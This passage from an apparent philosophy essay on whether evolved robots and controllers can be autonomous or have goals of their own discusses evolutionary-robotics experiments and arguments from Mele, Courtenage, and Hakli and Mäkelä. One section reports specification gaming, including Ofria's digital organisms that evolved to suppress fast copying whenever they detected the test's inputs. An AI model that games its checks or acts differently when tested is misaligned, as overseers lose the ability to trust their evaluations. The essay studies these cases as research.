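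By this measure, a simulated robot can never add a letter, because a programmer has to decide in advance which features of its world affect its sensors. Layzell had made no such decision about radio waves. Bird and colleagues knew of only one earlier device that had built new sensors. The cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated it in 1958. He passed current through a dish of iron salts, and metal threads grew between the electrodes. Threads that carried no current tended to dissolve. Pask trained the device in about half a day to distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100, by supplying more current when it responded as he wanted. *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors* also gives Pask's device as an artificial example of epistemic autonomy.

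Pask's threads grew inside the device that used them, whereas the radio's aerial arose over many generations of circuits. Each circuit's connections stayed fixed during its test, so no individual circuit built itself a sensor. This difference matters for autonomy. A late change to the article by Bird and colleagues credited the researchers with the aerial and input resistance ("We achieved this"). The journal later printed a correction that credited the circuits instead ("The circuits achieved this").

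The correction is fair, since nobody planned the aerial. But receiving radio signals raised fitness only because it produced a strong and apparently steady output, which Layzell had decided to reward. The method was new, but it served a goal he had set. Pask's device likewise distinguished tones because Pask rewarded it with current for doing so. Epistemic autonomy concerns what a device can detect, and a device could gain much of it without gaining any goals of its own. Robots have been slow to gain even this kind of autonomy. According to *Metasensor* (Braccini, 2024), designers still often overlook the potential of sensors. The paper proposes an extra component that would let a robot's sensing evolve.

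### When the criterion departs from the intention

The radio circuits met part of Layzell's criterion but were not what he wanted. Lehman and colleagues think this kind of mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in the field.

Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that did not move. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which produced creatures with a heavy head on a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some scored nearly ten times as well as earlier creatures.

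In another experiment, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tried to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were safe in every generation so that evolution could not build the answer into the genome. Some networks performed very well although they had hardly any connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by refusing the next object after a reward and eating the next one after a punishment. This strategy stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order.

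Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. To prevent mutations from speeding up the copying, he tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. After a while the organisms were copying themselves faster anyway. They had evolved to pass the test by not copying themselves when they received its particular inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking the copying rate along each line of descent.

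The toppling creature, like Harvey's spinning robots, did exactly what its designer's rule rewarded, so Popa could still attribute its goal to its designer, Krcah. That reply is weaker for the networks that ate every other object, because their success depended on the order of the objects, which the researchers had not thought of as part of the criterion. The radio similarly depended on computers that happened to be nearby. In such cases the selection criterion comes partly from a written rule and partly from accidents of the laboratory.

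This does not show that the goal belongs to the controller. A shopper who brings home 40 lemons because someone mistakenly wrote 40 instead of four on the shopping list is not pursuing a goal of their own.

### A robot that returned to its charger

The recharging robot, which Floreano and Mondada evolved after their corridor robot, is a better candidate for a robot with a goal of its own. They dropped the reward for driving straight and made the surroundings more complicated. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes an arena of 40 by 45 centimetres with a tower of small lamps in one corner. Beneath the tower, they painted a patch of floor black. The robot, a disc 55 millimetres across, had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. Driving onto the black patch recharged it instantly.

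At each step the robot earned

*v* × (1 − *s*)

where *v* is again the average speed of the wheels and *s* the strongest reading from any distance sensor. The wheels earned points for turning in either direction, so a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena. The experimenters gave no points for time on the black patch, where the nearby walls would have kept the score close to zero anyway.

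The formula doesn't include the battery, but the battery still affected the score. A robot stopped scoring when its charge ran out or after 150 steps, whichever came first, and the computer divided its total by 150 however long it had lasted. A robot that never recharged could therefore score at most a third of the maximum. A robot had to visit the patch at least twice to last the whole trial.

The controller had twelve inputs: eight distance sensors, two light sensors, a floor sensor and a battery gauge. They fed five interconnected neurons, which drove the two wheels. Evolution set the 102 connection weights and thresholds. The experimenters ran a population of 100 controllers on the real robot for 240 generations, which took ten days. During that time they entered the room only to replace blown bulbs. With real batteries, the experiment would have taken about six years.

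The best robot of the last generation crossed the arena in nearly straight lines at close to full speed, turning sharply at the walls. It headed for the patch only when its battery was almost empty, usually arriving with about a tenth of its charge left. Many evolved robots hover around their target, but this one turned round and left at once.

Floreano and Mondada placed the robot at four points equally far from the charger, once with a full battery and once with enough charge for about six steps. It avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. When they switched off the lamps, the robot still crossed the arena and turned at the walls, but it began to circle in the middle when its battery ran low, probably looking for the light. These tests are good evidence that its behaviour depended on its charge and that it used the light to find its way.

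Recordings from the network are harder to interpret. One of the five interconnected neurons stayed fairly quiet until the battery ran low, then grew steadily more active until the robot reached the charger. To test whether this neuron's activity also depended on location, the experimenters held the signals between the five neurons at their average values, moved the robot from point to point and took one reading at each. The activity varied with the robot's position and heading. Floreano and Mondada compared the neuron to cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular place. They concluded that the robot had an internal representation of the arena, reflecting "the goals defined by the robot itself".

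The map is weaker evidence for a representation than it looks. When the signals between the neurons were held constant, a neuron's activity depended only on the current sensor readings. Light readings vary with position and direction in any room with one lamp, so a neuron that received them could show a map-like pattern even if the robot didn't use it as a map. The experimenters did show that the robot's past mattered, since it could reach the charger from some places only if it was already moving when it got there. To show that the robot navigated by the map, they would have had to disturb that neuron alone and see whether the robot lost its way.

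The claim that recharging was a sub-goal doesn't depend on the map. Recharging raised the score only by giving the robot more time to earn points, and the fitness function included no term for it. Floreano and Mondada's later review, *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes recharging as a self-selected "goal" that served a more general criterion.

Calling the sub-goal of recharging "self-selected" understates the experimenters' role. The fitness function did not specify it, but they had set out to see whether the robot would learn to recharge. They built the charger, put a lamp over it, gave the robot a battery gauge and arranged for robots with flat batteries to stop scoring. In *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano presents this as a general method, in which the experimenter enriches the environment instead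 of describing the desired behaviour in the fitness function.

A second run from different starting weights succeeded in 150 generations, but when the arena had obstacles from the beginning, the robots did not learn to recharge regularly. When the experimenters added obstacles later, the best robots reached the charger from only a few starting positions, even after almost 1,000 hours.

### Telling a function from a side effect

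Removing part of an evolved system to see what fails can give a misleading picture of what that part does. When Floreano and Mondada cut all the feedback connections in the recharging robot's network, the robot could no longer navigate properly, so the test could not show whether the connections mattered specifically for recharging. Some of the drawing robots stopped when the experimenters switched off the light, because light kept their networks active, although they did not steer by it.

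Electronic circuits give stranger results. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two frequencies. When he disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, its performance got worse, although they should have made no difference. One of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the experimenters loaded the circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so unplugging the iron had probably disturbed the circuit enough to stop the oscillation, rather than removing part of its mechanism.

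Removing a trait can show at most that it plays a causal role, so comparing it with a rival trait is a better test of selected effects. The corridor robots evolved to drive well below their maximum speed. Floreano and Keller report that when researchers increased the speed, the robots collided more often because their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds. Faster robots would have lost points, which explains why slower ones took over.

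Changing the environment can separate a goal from the cues that lead to it. When Floreano and Mondada moved the lamp to another corner but left the charger where it was, the robot went to the lamp and stayed near it until its battery ran out. When they instead left the lamp in place and disabled the charger, the robot circled over the black patch until it had no charge left. It was evidently responding to light and black paint, which had always led to a recharge while it was evolving.

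The experimenters then moved the lamp to each of the three other corners and let evolution continue, starting each time from the population of generation 240. Within about 20 generations, some robots were recharging as well as the best had before. If selection had favoured approaching the lamp, the robots should have kept doing it. Instead, selection favoured robots that used the lamp differently and still reached the charger, which is strong evidence that the function of the old behaviour was to recharge.

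Relaxing selection can be just as informative. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which predator robots became so good at catching prey robots that they lost the ability to avoid walls. The predators nearly always caught the prey before they could hit a wall, so controllers that would have crashed no longer lost points. Researchers could test the recharging robot in a similar way by giving it a battery that never runs down and continuing the evolution. If visits to the charger spread because they prolonged the trial, they should gradually disappear.

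Such a test would also help explain an experiment by Sara Mitri and colleagues, in which robots with blue lights looked for food. Some robots lit up when they found it and then drove behind it, which hid the light from their competitors. Concealment may have been a sub-goal, but a robot has to stop somewhere near the food and could end up behind it by chance. If the function of driving behind the food was to hide the light, the habit should fade over generations without competitors.

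Experimenters who keep complete records could compare robots with and without the mutation that first led to recharging. Floreano's workstation tracked every population as it evolved.

| Result | Classification | Evidence, or a test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning towards a light | new means | it worked at speeds where the expected circuit failed |
| Walking on elbows; toppling instead of jumping | new means | the behaviour itself earned the score |
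| Spacing of the drawn curves | new means | the gap suited the food discs; larger discs should widen it |
| Laying a line on the first lap | sub-goal at most | erasing the line should lower the score |
| Radio reception | new means | the circuits had an aerial; blocking radio signals should lower their scores |
| Eating every other object | new means | it failed when the order was random |
| Not copying during Ofria's test | sub-goal | the organisms changed when he changed the test |
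| Hiding behind food | possible sub-goal | it should fade without competitors |
| Returning to the charger | sub-goal | battery tests and renewed selection |
| Approaching a misplaced lamp | error or new end | the robot would need to be able to learn |

### Has any controller acquired a new end?

Steady selection works against new goals, because a controller that spends time on something that earns no points tends to be replaced by one that doesn't. A new goal could survive if it barely lowered the controller's score, like the flick at the end of a line. It could also appear after selection had ended, when the surroundings changed.

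The robot with the misplaced lamp is an example of such a change. It kept approaching the light until its battery was flat, although this no longer served the criterion. An observer who had seen the robot only in this arena might reasonably say that it wanted light, but one who knew its history would say that it was looking for the charger in the wrong place. Similarly, newly hatched sea turtles sometimes crawl towards the lights of a beachfront hotel because a bright horizon used to mean the sea. Biologists treat this as a mistake rather than as evidence of a new goal.

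Sometimes a means becomes an end. Human beings probably evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy. People who order a diet cola want it even though they know it contains almost no energy, so it is hard to describe their order as a mistake about where to find energy. The robot has no comparable knowledge. Its weights stay the same however often the lamp fails to lead to a charge, so its behaviour could not show whether it wants light or mistakes the lamp for a sign of the charger.

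A robot that could learn would allow a real test. The experimenters could let it find the charger in its dark corner several times, until it went there reliably whenever its battery was low. If it then drove to the lamp only when it was fully charged, even when this lowered its score, it would have come to seek light for its own sake.

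## Does construction before operation take autonomy away?

The recharging robot couldn't learn that someone had moved the lamp, because its evolution was over and nothing could change its weights any more. Most evolved robots are in the same position, because their evolution ends before they start work. An obvious objection to calling such a robot autonomous relies on nothing but this order of events:

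1. A process that other people set up produced the robot's controller.
2. That process ended before the robot began to operate, and nothing has changed the controller since.
3. Everything the robot now does follows from its controller and from what its sensors pick up.
4. When people fix a controller in advance, they impose on the robot whatever follows from it.
5. A robot is not autonomous in doing what other people have imposed on it.
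6. The evolved robot is therefore not autonomous.

The first three premises are true of most evolved robots, and the fifth is close to the definition that the DrawBots team used. The fourth is doubtful because "impose" can mean either that other people steer the robot through its controller or that they installed its goals and then left it to act on its own. A robot that nobody steers may still have goals that somebody installed, so anyone defending the robot's autonomy has to answer both versions of the objection.

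### Shaping a controller and steering a robot

The offline-online distinction answers the objection that the people who bred the robot are steering it, because they no longer control what it does once it is operating. Floreano and Mondada's robot stayed near the misplaced lamp until its battery was flat, whereas anyone steering it to the charger would have turned it round.

Brown and colleagues come close to this reply but cannot rely on it entirely, because they also exclude behaviour that a programmer imposes, and programmers work in advance. Bird and colleagues also count advance influence against autonomy. They thought a fitness function containing artistic knowledge might produce more attractive drawings, but only by compromising the robots' autonomy. If only control during operation mattered, the artistic function would not reduce the robots' autonomy.

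Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), two critics of robot autonomy, draw much the same distinction in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They compare robots with companies and other organised groups, which people also create for their own purposes. A group always remains under its members' control because it can act only through them, but a robot at some point becomes able to act without continuous human control. They accept that this ability makes the robot autonomous in the engineers' sense, and look for a different reason to deny it the autonomy that moral responsibility requires.

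The reply does not favour evolved robots over hand-programmed ones, since both run unattended. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, found a similar problem in defining autonomy for artistic software. One of his conditions is that a system judge its creations without consulting anyone at the time. A system can easily meet this condition using standards that a programmer wrote beforehand. Jennings therefore also requires the system to change its standards without being told when or how, and not purely at random. A light-seeking robot with fixed weights could not do that, whether evolution or a programmer chose the weights.

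Timing alone is also a poor guide to whether someone is steering. Suppose an operator drives a robot with a joystick, records every command, and has the recording drive the robot the next day. Nobody has online control of the robot during the replay, yet the operator chose every turn it makes. It would be odd to call the robot autonomous just because she chose them a day earlier.

Unlike a controller, the recording does not adjust the robot's movements to the room, so the robot will hit a chair placed in its way. The light-seeker will turn towards a lamp even in a place that no one considered when breeding it. The reply is therefore more convincing as the claim that people are not steering a robot when its movements depend on circumstances they neither controlled nor anticipated. This version excludes the recording, but it does not make the evolved robot more autonomous than a designed one,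 because Braitenberg's hand-wired vehicle follows a lamp just as readily. An argument that the evolved robot is more autonomous would have to show that breeding a controller in advance leaves a robot more autonomy than writing one.

### Goals installed in advance

A person can do exactly what they want and still be under someone else's control, if the other person arranged for them to want it. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that design controls every machine in a similar way.

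Courtenage distinguishes restricting someone's options from tampering with their ability to choose. Suppose a schemer secretly blocks all of a man's options except those that will hurt a certain victim. If the man then ruins the victim's reputation because he truly wants to, he can still be responsible for it. But if the schemer instead plants beliefs and desires in him so that he cannot conceive of doing anything except hurting the victim, he is not responsible. Courtenage thinks machines resemble the man in the second case. People build a machine to achieve some goal and need assurance from its design that it will, so the design determines what the machine seeks as well as what it can do.

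Random mutation affects which controller emerges from evolution, but it doesn't give the controller any influence over its own design. Courtenage argues that when a machine makes some of its decisions randomly, the designer still chose to use randomness and told the machine to act on the result. An experimenter who breeds controllers likewise chose to use random mutation, and decided which mutants to keep.

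Courtenage allows that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. The example is a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn how to do this from the happy people it meets. Courtenage doesn't say how weak the design would have to be. An implicit fitness function may not qualify, because it mainly leaves the means open, whereas the happy robot has to work out part of what its goal is.

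Courtenage's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than having goals. A toddler who wants a biscuit has a goal of her own long before anyone would hold her responsible for taking one. The comparison with manipulation is also incomplete, because the schemer's victim already existed and could have wanted other things, whereas the evolved robot had no earlier desires to replace. Alfred Mele, a philosopher of free will, points out that, strictly speaking, nobody can manipulate a human being who does not yet exist. It therefore takes a separate argument to show that designing an agent from the start is as bad as interfering with one later.

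### Animals are also finished in advance

According to the parity argument, if an earlier process can fix an animal's behaviour without taking away its autonomy, then fixing a robot's behaviour before it operates cannot by itself take away the robot's autonomy. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Natural selection shaped this behaviour before the chick hatched, and the chick had no part in that process. Yet the chick itself does the pushing, and nobody supposes that something else is acting through it.

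The argument refutes the fourth premise as stated, but it doesn't show that any robot is autonomous. A mousetrap also does what somebody prepared it to do, and no one thinks it is as autonomous as a cuckoo.

Critics can answer that the cuckoo will go on to learn, whereas the robot's weights stay the same. That difference is real, but the chick evicts the eggs before it has had much chance to learn. Critics can also point out that the chick may starve if it has to share its food, while nothing is at stake for the robot. This may well matter more than the robot's past. But it concerns what the robot is like now and would apply equally to a robot that came into existence by accident, so critics who rely on it are no longer objecting that the robot was constructed in advance.

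Defenders of the objection must find something wrong with how the robot came about. The most likely candidate is intention, since the experimenter wanted robots to reach the light, while nobody wanted cuckoos to evict eggs. Popa would add that this makes the goal the experimenter's. The question is then whether another agent's plan can deprive a creature of autonomy that the same creature would have had without the plan. Mele's examples concern almost exactly this question.

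### Ann, Beth and values that nobody can shed

Hakli and Mäkelä grant future robots every capacity that moral agency requires, including emotions and critical reflection on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be autonomous, because of how they acquired those capacities. Granting the capacities avoids the usual exchange, in which critics of robot responsibility argue that robots lack some capacity, such as consciousness, and engineers promise to build it into the next model.

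They base this on Mele's story of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over years. Their dean, wanting more work from Beth, hires psychologists to discover what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

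Mele explains the difference through what he calls compulsion. A person is compelled to hold a value if their psychology prevents them from getting rid of it or greatly weakening it. They hold a value authentically only if they are not compelled to hold it or they arranged the compulsion themselves. Someone who deliberately made herself unable to give up a value could therefore still hold it authentically.

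Beth's case differs from a robot's because the brainwashers destroyed values she already had. To cover agents without earlier values, Mele imagines a devil who creates someone with certain unsheddable values from the beginning. The devil hasn't overridden any capacity for self-control, since the person had none before, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this person. Even a robot that learns needs a goal, such as maximising a reward function, and it cannot discard the one its programmers supplied.

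The evolved light-seeker fits this description awkwardly, since its two weights contain nothing like a reward function. But the robot can't get rid of its tendency to approach light and did not arrange to have it, so if the tendency counts as a value, it is compelled. The tendency's evolutionary origin doesn't change this, because Mele does not require a compulsion to come from an agent. Hakli and Mäkelä mention evolution only in passing, as a way the most sophisticated robot imaginable might come about.

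The same feature of Mele's account weakens Hakli and Mäkelä's answer to the parity argument. They consider a human version of the argument, on which genes and upbringing make people what they are, and reply that the kind of determination matters. But if a mindless process can compel, then natural selection has compelled nearly everyone to dislike pain. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people can shed many other attitudes. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy after years of bloodshed and becomes a peace activist. But he impresses us because of an ability he has now. A robot that could revise its values as thoroughly would have the same ability, and Hakli and Mäkelä had offered to grant robots the capacities of moral agents.

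Ann and Beth may still differ in autonomy because of their histories, if Ann came to her values through her own reflection. The robot and the cuckoo can't be distinguished this way, because neither chose the tendencies it started with. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, again conclude that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy needed for responsibility. This has some force as an explanation of why robots are not like responsible adults, but it gives no reason to think that robots are less autonomous than simple animals.

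### Ernie, whom a goddess designed

In a later thought experiment, Mele removed the compelled values and left only the design. A goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe, one whose past and laws allow only one future. Because she knows the past and the laws completely, she can work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks over what to do and does what Diana planned.

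Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, quotes Mele's description of Ernie as mentally healthy, ideally self-controlled and having "no relevant compelled or coercively produced attitudes". Hakli and Mäkelä's complaint about robots therefore doesn't apply to him. If something is wrong with Ernie's autonomy, it must be the way he began. Mele's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
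2. In a deterministic universe, no difference that matters for freedom or responsibility separates the origin of Ernie's zygote from the origin of anyone else's.
3. Nobody in a deterministic universe is therefore free or morally responsible.

Mele reverses the parity argument. Defenders of robot autonomy start with animals that seem autonomous and conclude that constructing a machine before it operates does not take its autonomy away. Mele starts with Ernie, a designed man who seems unfree, and concludes that ordinary people in a deterministic universe are no freer. Both arguments depend on the claim that being designed and arising naturally are alike in the relevant respects, so anyone who accepts that claim has to decide whether to rely on the judgment about Ernie or the one about the ordinary case.

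Compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if the past determines everything they do, resist the argument at different points. Fischer thinks that Ernie can be responsible. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* classes his view as a "soft-line" reply, meaning that some kinds of manipulation remove responsibility and others do not. Fischer counts intentional design at the very start among those that do not. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* also defends this position and suggests why the zygote argument appeals to people despite being mistaken. Other compatibilists agree that Ernie is unfree but say that ordinary people differ from him because nobody planned their actions and arranged for them to happen. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) distinguishes four readings of the argument and concludes that none threatens compatibilism.

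Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, argues that the premises don't support the intended conclusion that determinism takes freedom away. They show at most that determinism and a lack of freedom go together, perhaps for some unrelated reason. Mickelson suggests that Ernie lacks freedom because he did not create himself in the way that freedom would require, which would be true whether or not the laws of nature were deterministic.

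If Ernie is free, an evolved robot's makers do not deprive it of autonomy just by designing it. If he is unfree because Diana intended his particular action, the robot may have a stronger claim to autonomy than he does, since no experimenter chooses a particular turn it will make on a particular afternoon. If he is unfree because he did not create himself, the robot is unfree too, but so are the cuckoo and the experimenter. None of these diagnoses makes construction before operation a special problem for robots.

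Unlike the light-seeker, Ernie can deliberate and control himself. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia draws on the theory of control that Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza and finds two conditions in it that persons can satisfy but autonomous systems cannot. A robot might therefore fail to be autonomous on Fischer's own theory, even though being designed in advance does not take away an agent's autonomy.

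### Selection without foresight

An experimenter who breeds light-seeking machines is only loosely comparable to Diana, because she knows which behavior will score points but not which weights will produce it. She may never look at the weights. A programmer has to work out the steering rule before writing it down. If design threatens autonomy because someone worked everything out beforehand, breeding a controller might avoid the problem.

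Boden supports this idea only in part. An artist-programmer such as Paul Brown has not specified an evolved drawing robot in detail, because many random mutations helped produce it. If the robots suddenly adopted a new style because of some accident in their surroundings, Brown could not take credit for starting it. But Boden suggests that he could perhaps take credit for causing it, because the style would last only if he approved it himself or if it satisfied a fitness function that developed under his direction.

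A change to Mele's story separates selection from planning more clearly. In this version, Diana is bad at calculation, so she makes a million copies of the universe, puts a different random zygote in each, and watches for thirty years. In one copy, a man does what she wants. She then creates the same zygote in the original universe, and because everything is deterministic, the man it becomes does the same thing. Nobody planned this Ernie's genes, yet it is hard to believe that he is freer than the first Ernie. In both cases Diana chose the zygote to get the result she intended, though here she found it by trial and error instead of deduction.

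An experimenter can also learn to predict nearly everything an evolved controller will do after it has evolved, by running it in a simulator for a month before putting it into a robot. Watching the controller does not change it, so this can hardly reduce the robot's autonomy. Programmers do not always foresee what their programs will do either, and people who write chess programs often lose to them. The surprises that Lehman and colleagues collected are good evidence that evolution finds solutions people had not thought of, but whether a result surprises people depends on what they expected.

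Anyone who thinks intentions can take autonomy away may still care that people set up this selection for a purpose. On that view, the light-seeker is in the same category as the hand-programmed robot, because somebody wanted both to reach the light.

### Two identical controllers

In *Autonomy, Signature and Creativity*, Brown asks whether people who cannot design an autonomous agent might instead make a system that evolves, learns for itself and eventually displays autonomy. This idea is hard to test on a large network, because nobody could write one by hand, but easy to test on a controller with two weights.

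Suppose that after two hundred generations the best light-seeker has an uncrossed weight of −1 and a crossed weight of about 4.25. An engineer who has never heard of the experiment uses the wheel equations to choose the same weights, then enters the same sixteen bits into a robot of the same make. If a lamp to the left makes the left sensor read 0.8 and the right sensor 0.4, the left wheel of each robot receives a command of 0.9 and the right wheel one of 3.0, so both robots turn left. Their commands will also match for every other pair of readings.

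| Position | Evolved robot | Typed robot | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline-online reply | nobody is steering it | nobody is steering it | both run unattended |
| Bird and Stokes | autonomous | not autonomous | a programmer imposed one behaviour and not the other |
| Boden's three dimensions | slightly more autonomous | slightly less autonomous | the origin of the mechanism |
| Selected-effect theory | the crossed connection has the function of turning the robot to the light | no such function | one connection has a history of selection |
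| Popa | the goal is the experimenter's | the goal is the engineer's | a person set each goal |
| Haselager | no goal of its own | no goal of its own | neither regulates its own condition |
| Courtenage | not free | not free | people designed both for a purpose |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | compelled, if it has values | compelled, if it has values | neither can shed its tendency to seek light |

Those who distinguish the two robots do so entirely by their histories. Selected-effect theorists have a clear reason for this. If the crossed connection breaks in both robots, the evolved robot's connection no longer does what caused earlier copies to spread, while the typed robot's connection only stops doing what the engineer wanted. The connections therefore differ in what they are for, and this difference can be real even if it doesn't affect whether either robot has a goal.

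Bird and Stokes's test has more trouble with the pair. In offline evolution, the evolved weights usually go from the simulator to the robot over a cable or radio link, but an assistant could read them off a screen and type them in, and the robot would still have an evolved controller. So typing in the weights does not impose the behaviour. The engineer differs from the assistant in that she worked out the weights herself. It is hard to see how her reasoning could make one of two identical robots less autonomous than the other.

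Mele might reply that Ann and Beth are also alike, yet their pasts still affect whether each is autonomous. But that story is persuasive in large part because the dean took away a life that Beth had built, valued and would have objected to losing. Neither robot had any earlier goals for anyone to override in making it seek light.

A third robot, produced by chance, poses a further problem for the test. In the first generation, before any selection, the computer fills each genome with random bits. The chance that a given genome contains these particular sixteen bits is one in 65,536, so sooner or later some experimenter will get them by luck. No programmer imposed anything on that robot, so it passes the test at least as well as the one that took two hundred generations to produce. Selection made a working controller far more likely, and perhaps gave the crossed connection a function, but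 it added nothing to the kind of autonomy the test measures.

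## Does evolving or learning during operation change the answer?

The bred light-seeker, its twin with typed-in weights and the lucky one from the first generation all start work with two weights that never change. If that is why they lack autonomy, the obvious remedy is to let some of the construction happen while the robot is running. Engineers have let a robot's connections change during its life, run the evolution on board, spread it across a group of robots, and extended it to the robots' bodies. People still supply something in every case, and what they supply matters more than when they supply it.

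### Connections that change while the robot works

A genome normally encodes connection weights. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai instead encoded rules for changing the weights. The weights started at small random values in every robot of every generation, so even a robot with many successful ancestors began by moving more or less at random.

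The rules were variants of an old idea in neuroscience, named after Donald Hebb, that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. In the plainest variant, the change in a weight *w* is

Δ*w* = (1 − *w*)*xy*

where *x* is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal and *y* that of the neuron that receives it. The factor (1 − *w*) keeps the weight from growing past 1. Every tenth of a second, the robot multiplied this change by a learning rate and added it to the weight. With *w* = 0.2, *x* = 0.9, *y* = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.5, for instance, one step raises the weight to about 0.49. Two other variants could also weaken a connection when only one of its neurons was active, and the fourth strengthened connections between neurons with similar activity.

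Each neuron had five bits in the genome: one for the sign of its outgoing signals, two for the rule that its incoming connections followed and two for their learning rate. The network had twelve neurons, so the whole genome took 60 bits. Giving each of the 144 connections its own five bits would have taken 720.

The robot had to switch on a lamp at one end of an arena by driving over a black patch at the other end, then go to the lamp. Its score was the share of its 50 seconds that it spent under the lit lamp. The best robots with changing connections scored about 0.6, against 0.5 for robots with evolved fixed weights. They reached 0.5 in about 40 generations, while the fixed-weight robots took more than 100. The fixed-weight robots looped round the arena the same way whether the lamp was on or off, while those with changing connections drove fairly directly to the black patch and then headed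 for the light. Networks with random noise added to their weights scored only 0.1 to 0.2, so random change does not explain the improvement.

Floreano and Urzelai then moved the controllers from the small Khepera robot to the Koala, a larger machine with six wheels and different sensors. They report that the move did not affect the adaptive controllers, but their averages for individual robots fell from about 0.50 on the Khepera to 0.32 on the Koala, though the two set-ups were not identical. The fixed controllers did much worse, falling from about 0.30 to 0.07.

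One cannot object that nothing has changed this robot's controller since it began to operate. Two robots with the same genome can end up with different weights, depending on what each has been through. That is a real gain on Boden's scale, because a robot's own past now helps to shape its responses. But a critic can still point out that people fixed in advance the rules by which the weights change. Floreano and Urzelai chose the four rules, built the arena and decided to reward standing under a lit lamp. They also declined to call the changes learning, because they had no evidence that the robots acquired new competences or stored knowledge.

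The parity argument applies to this version of the objection too, since a baby doesn't choose her ways of learning either.

Ezequiel Di Paolo built a simulated agent based on Ashby's idea that an animal reorganises itself when its essential variables leave their bounds. In Di Paolo's agent, these variables were the activity levels of its neurons. The connections governed by a neuron's activity stayed the same while that activity was within bounds. When it left those bounds, the connections changed until it returned.

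Di Paolo evolved agents to approach lights and then swapped their left and right sensors, much as a psychologist had once fitted people with spectacles that distorted their vision. The swap made agents that were wired to turn towards a light turn away from it. Given time, changes in an agent's connections could restore its ability to approach lights, although selection had never rewarded agents for coping with swapped sensors.

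Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, followed such a recovery in detail. They simulated an agent with three neurons for 15,000 seconds and swapped its sensors every 250 seconds. After the first swap, it mostly turned on the spot. Its success with swapped sensors rose over roughly the first 10,000 seconds, until it could approach lights with the sensors in either arrangement. By then a single set of connections worked for both arrangements, so the agent no longer had to become unstable and rewire itself at each swap.

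This recovery was less spontaneous than Di Paolo's. Santos and colleagues rewarded their agents for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons within bounds. They also penalised agents for coping with swapped sensors in the first half of their lives and rewarded them for it in the second half. The fitness function therefore specified the recovery and roughly when it should happen. Di Paolo's agents are better evidence that a controller can repair itself in a way nobody selected for.

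However, the agents repaired the behaviour that Di Paolo had rewarded. An agent sitting in the dark with quiet neurons could in principle have been just as stable, and if one had settled there and stayed, it would have been a candidate for a new end. The agents that recovered had found a new means to the old end, like a resourceful commuter who finds another route to the same office when a bridge closes.

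### A robot that carries its own fitness function

Even when a robot's connections change during operation, its evolution took place beforehand. In *An Algorithm for Distributed On-line, On-board Evolutionary Robotics*, Karafotias, Haasdijk and Eiben (2011) instead had robots evolve while operating. They wanted robots to cope with situations their designers had not foreseen, "without humans in the loop", and tested two algorithms on groups of ten simulated e-pucks.

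In one algorithm, each robot kept its own small population of controllers. A new controller drove the robot for a fixed time and replaced the worst of the others if it scored better. In the other algorithm, each robot had a single controller. From time to time, the robot compared scores with another robot and might then replace its controller with a mutated blend of both robots' controllers. Bad controllers wasted working time because they were tested during operation, so Karafotias and colleagues measured the robots' average performance rather than the quality of the best controller.

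The robots had three tasks, each with its own scoring formula. One rewarded bright readings from the light sensors. Another rewarded fast, straight driving that kept clear of obstacles, much like the formula for Floreano and Mondada's corridor robot. In the third task, patrolling, each robot left a simulated scent trail and earned points for being where there was little scent and no obstacle, which was meant to spread the group across the arena.

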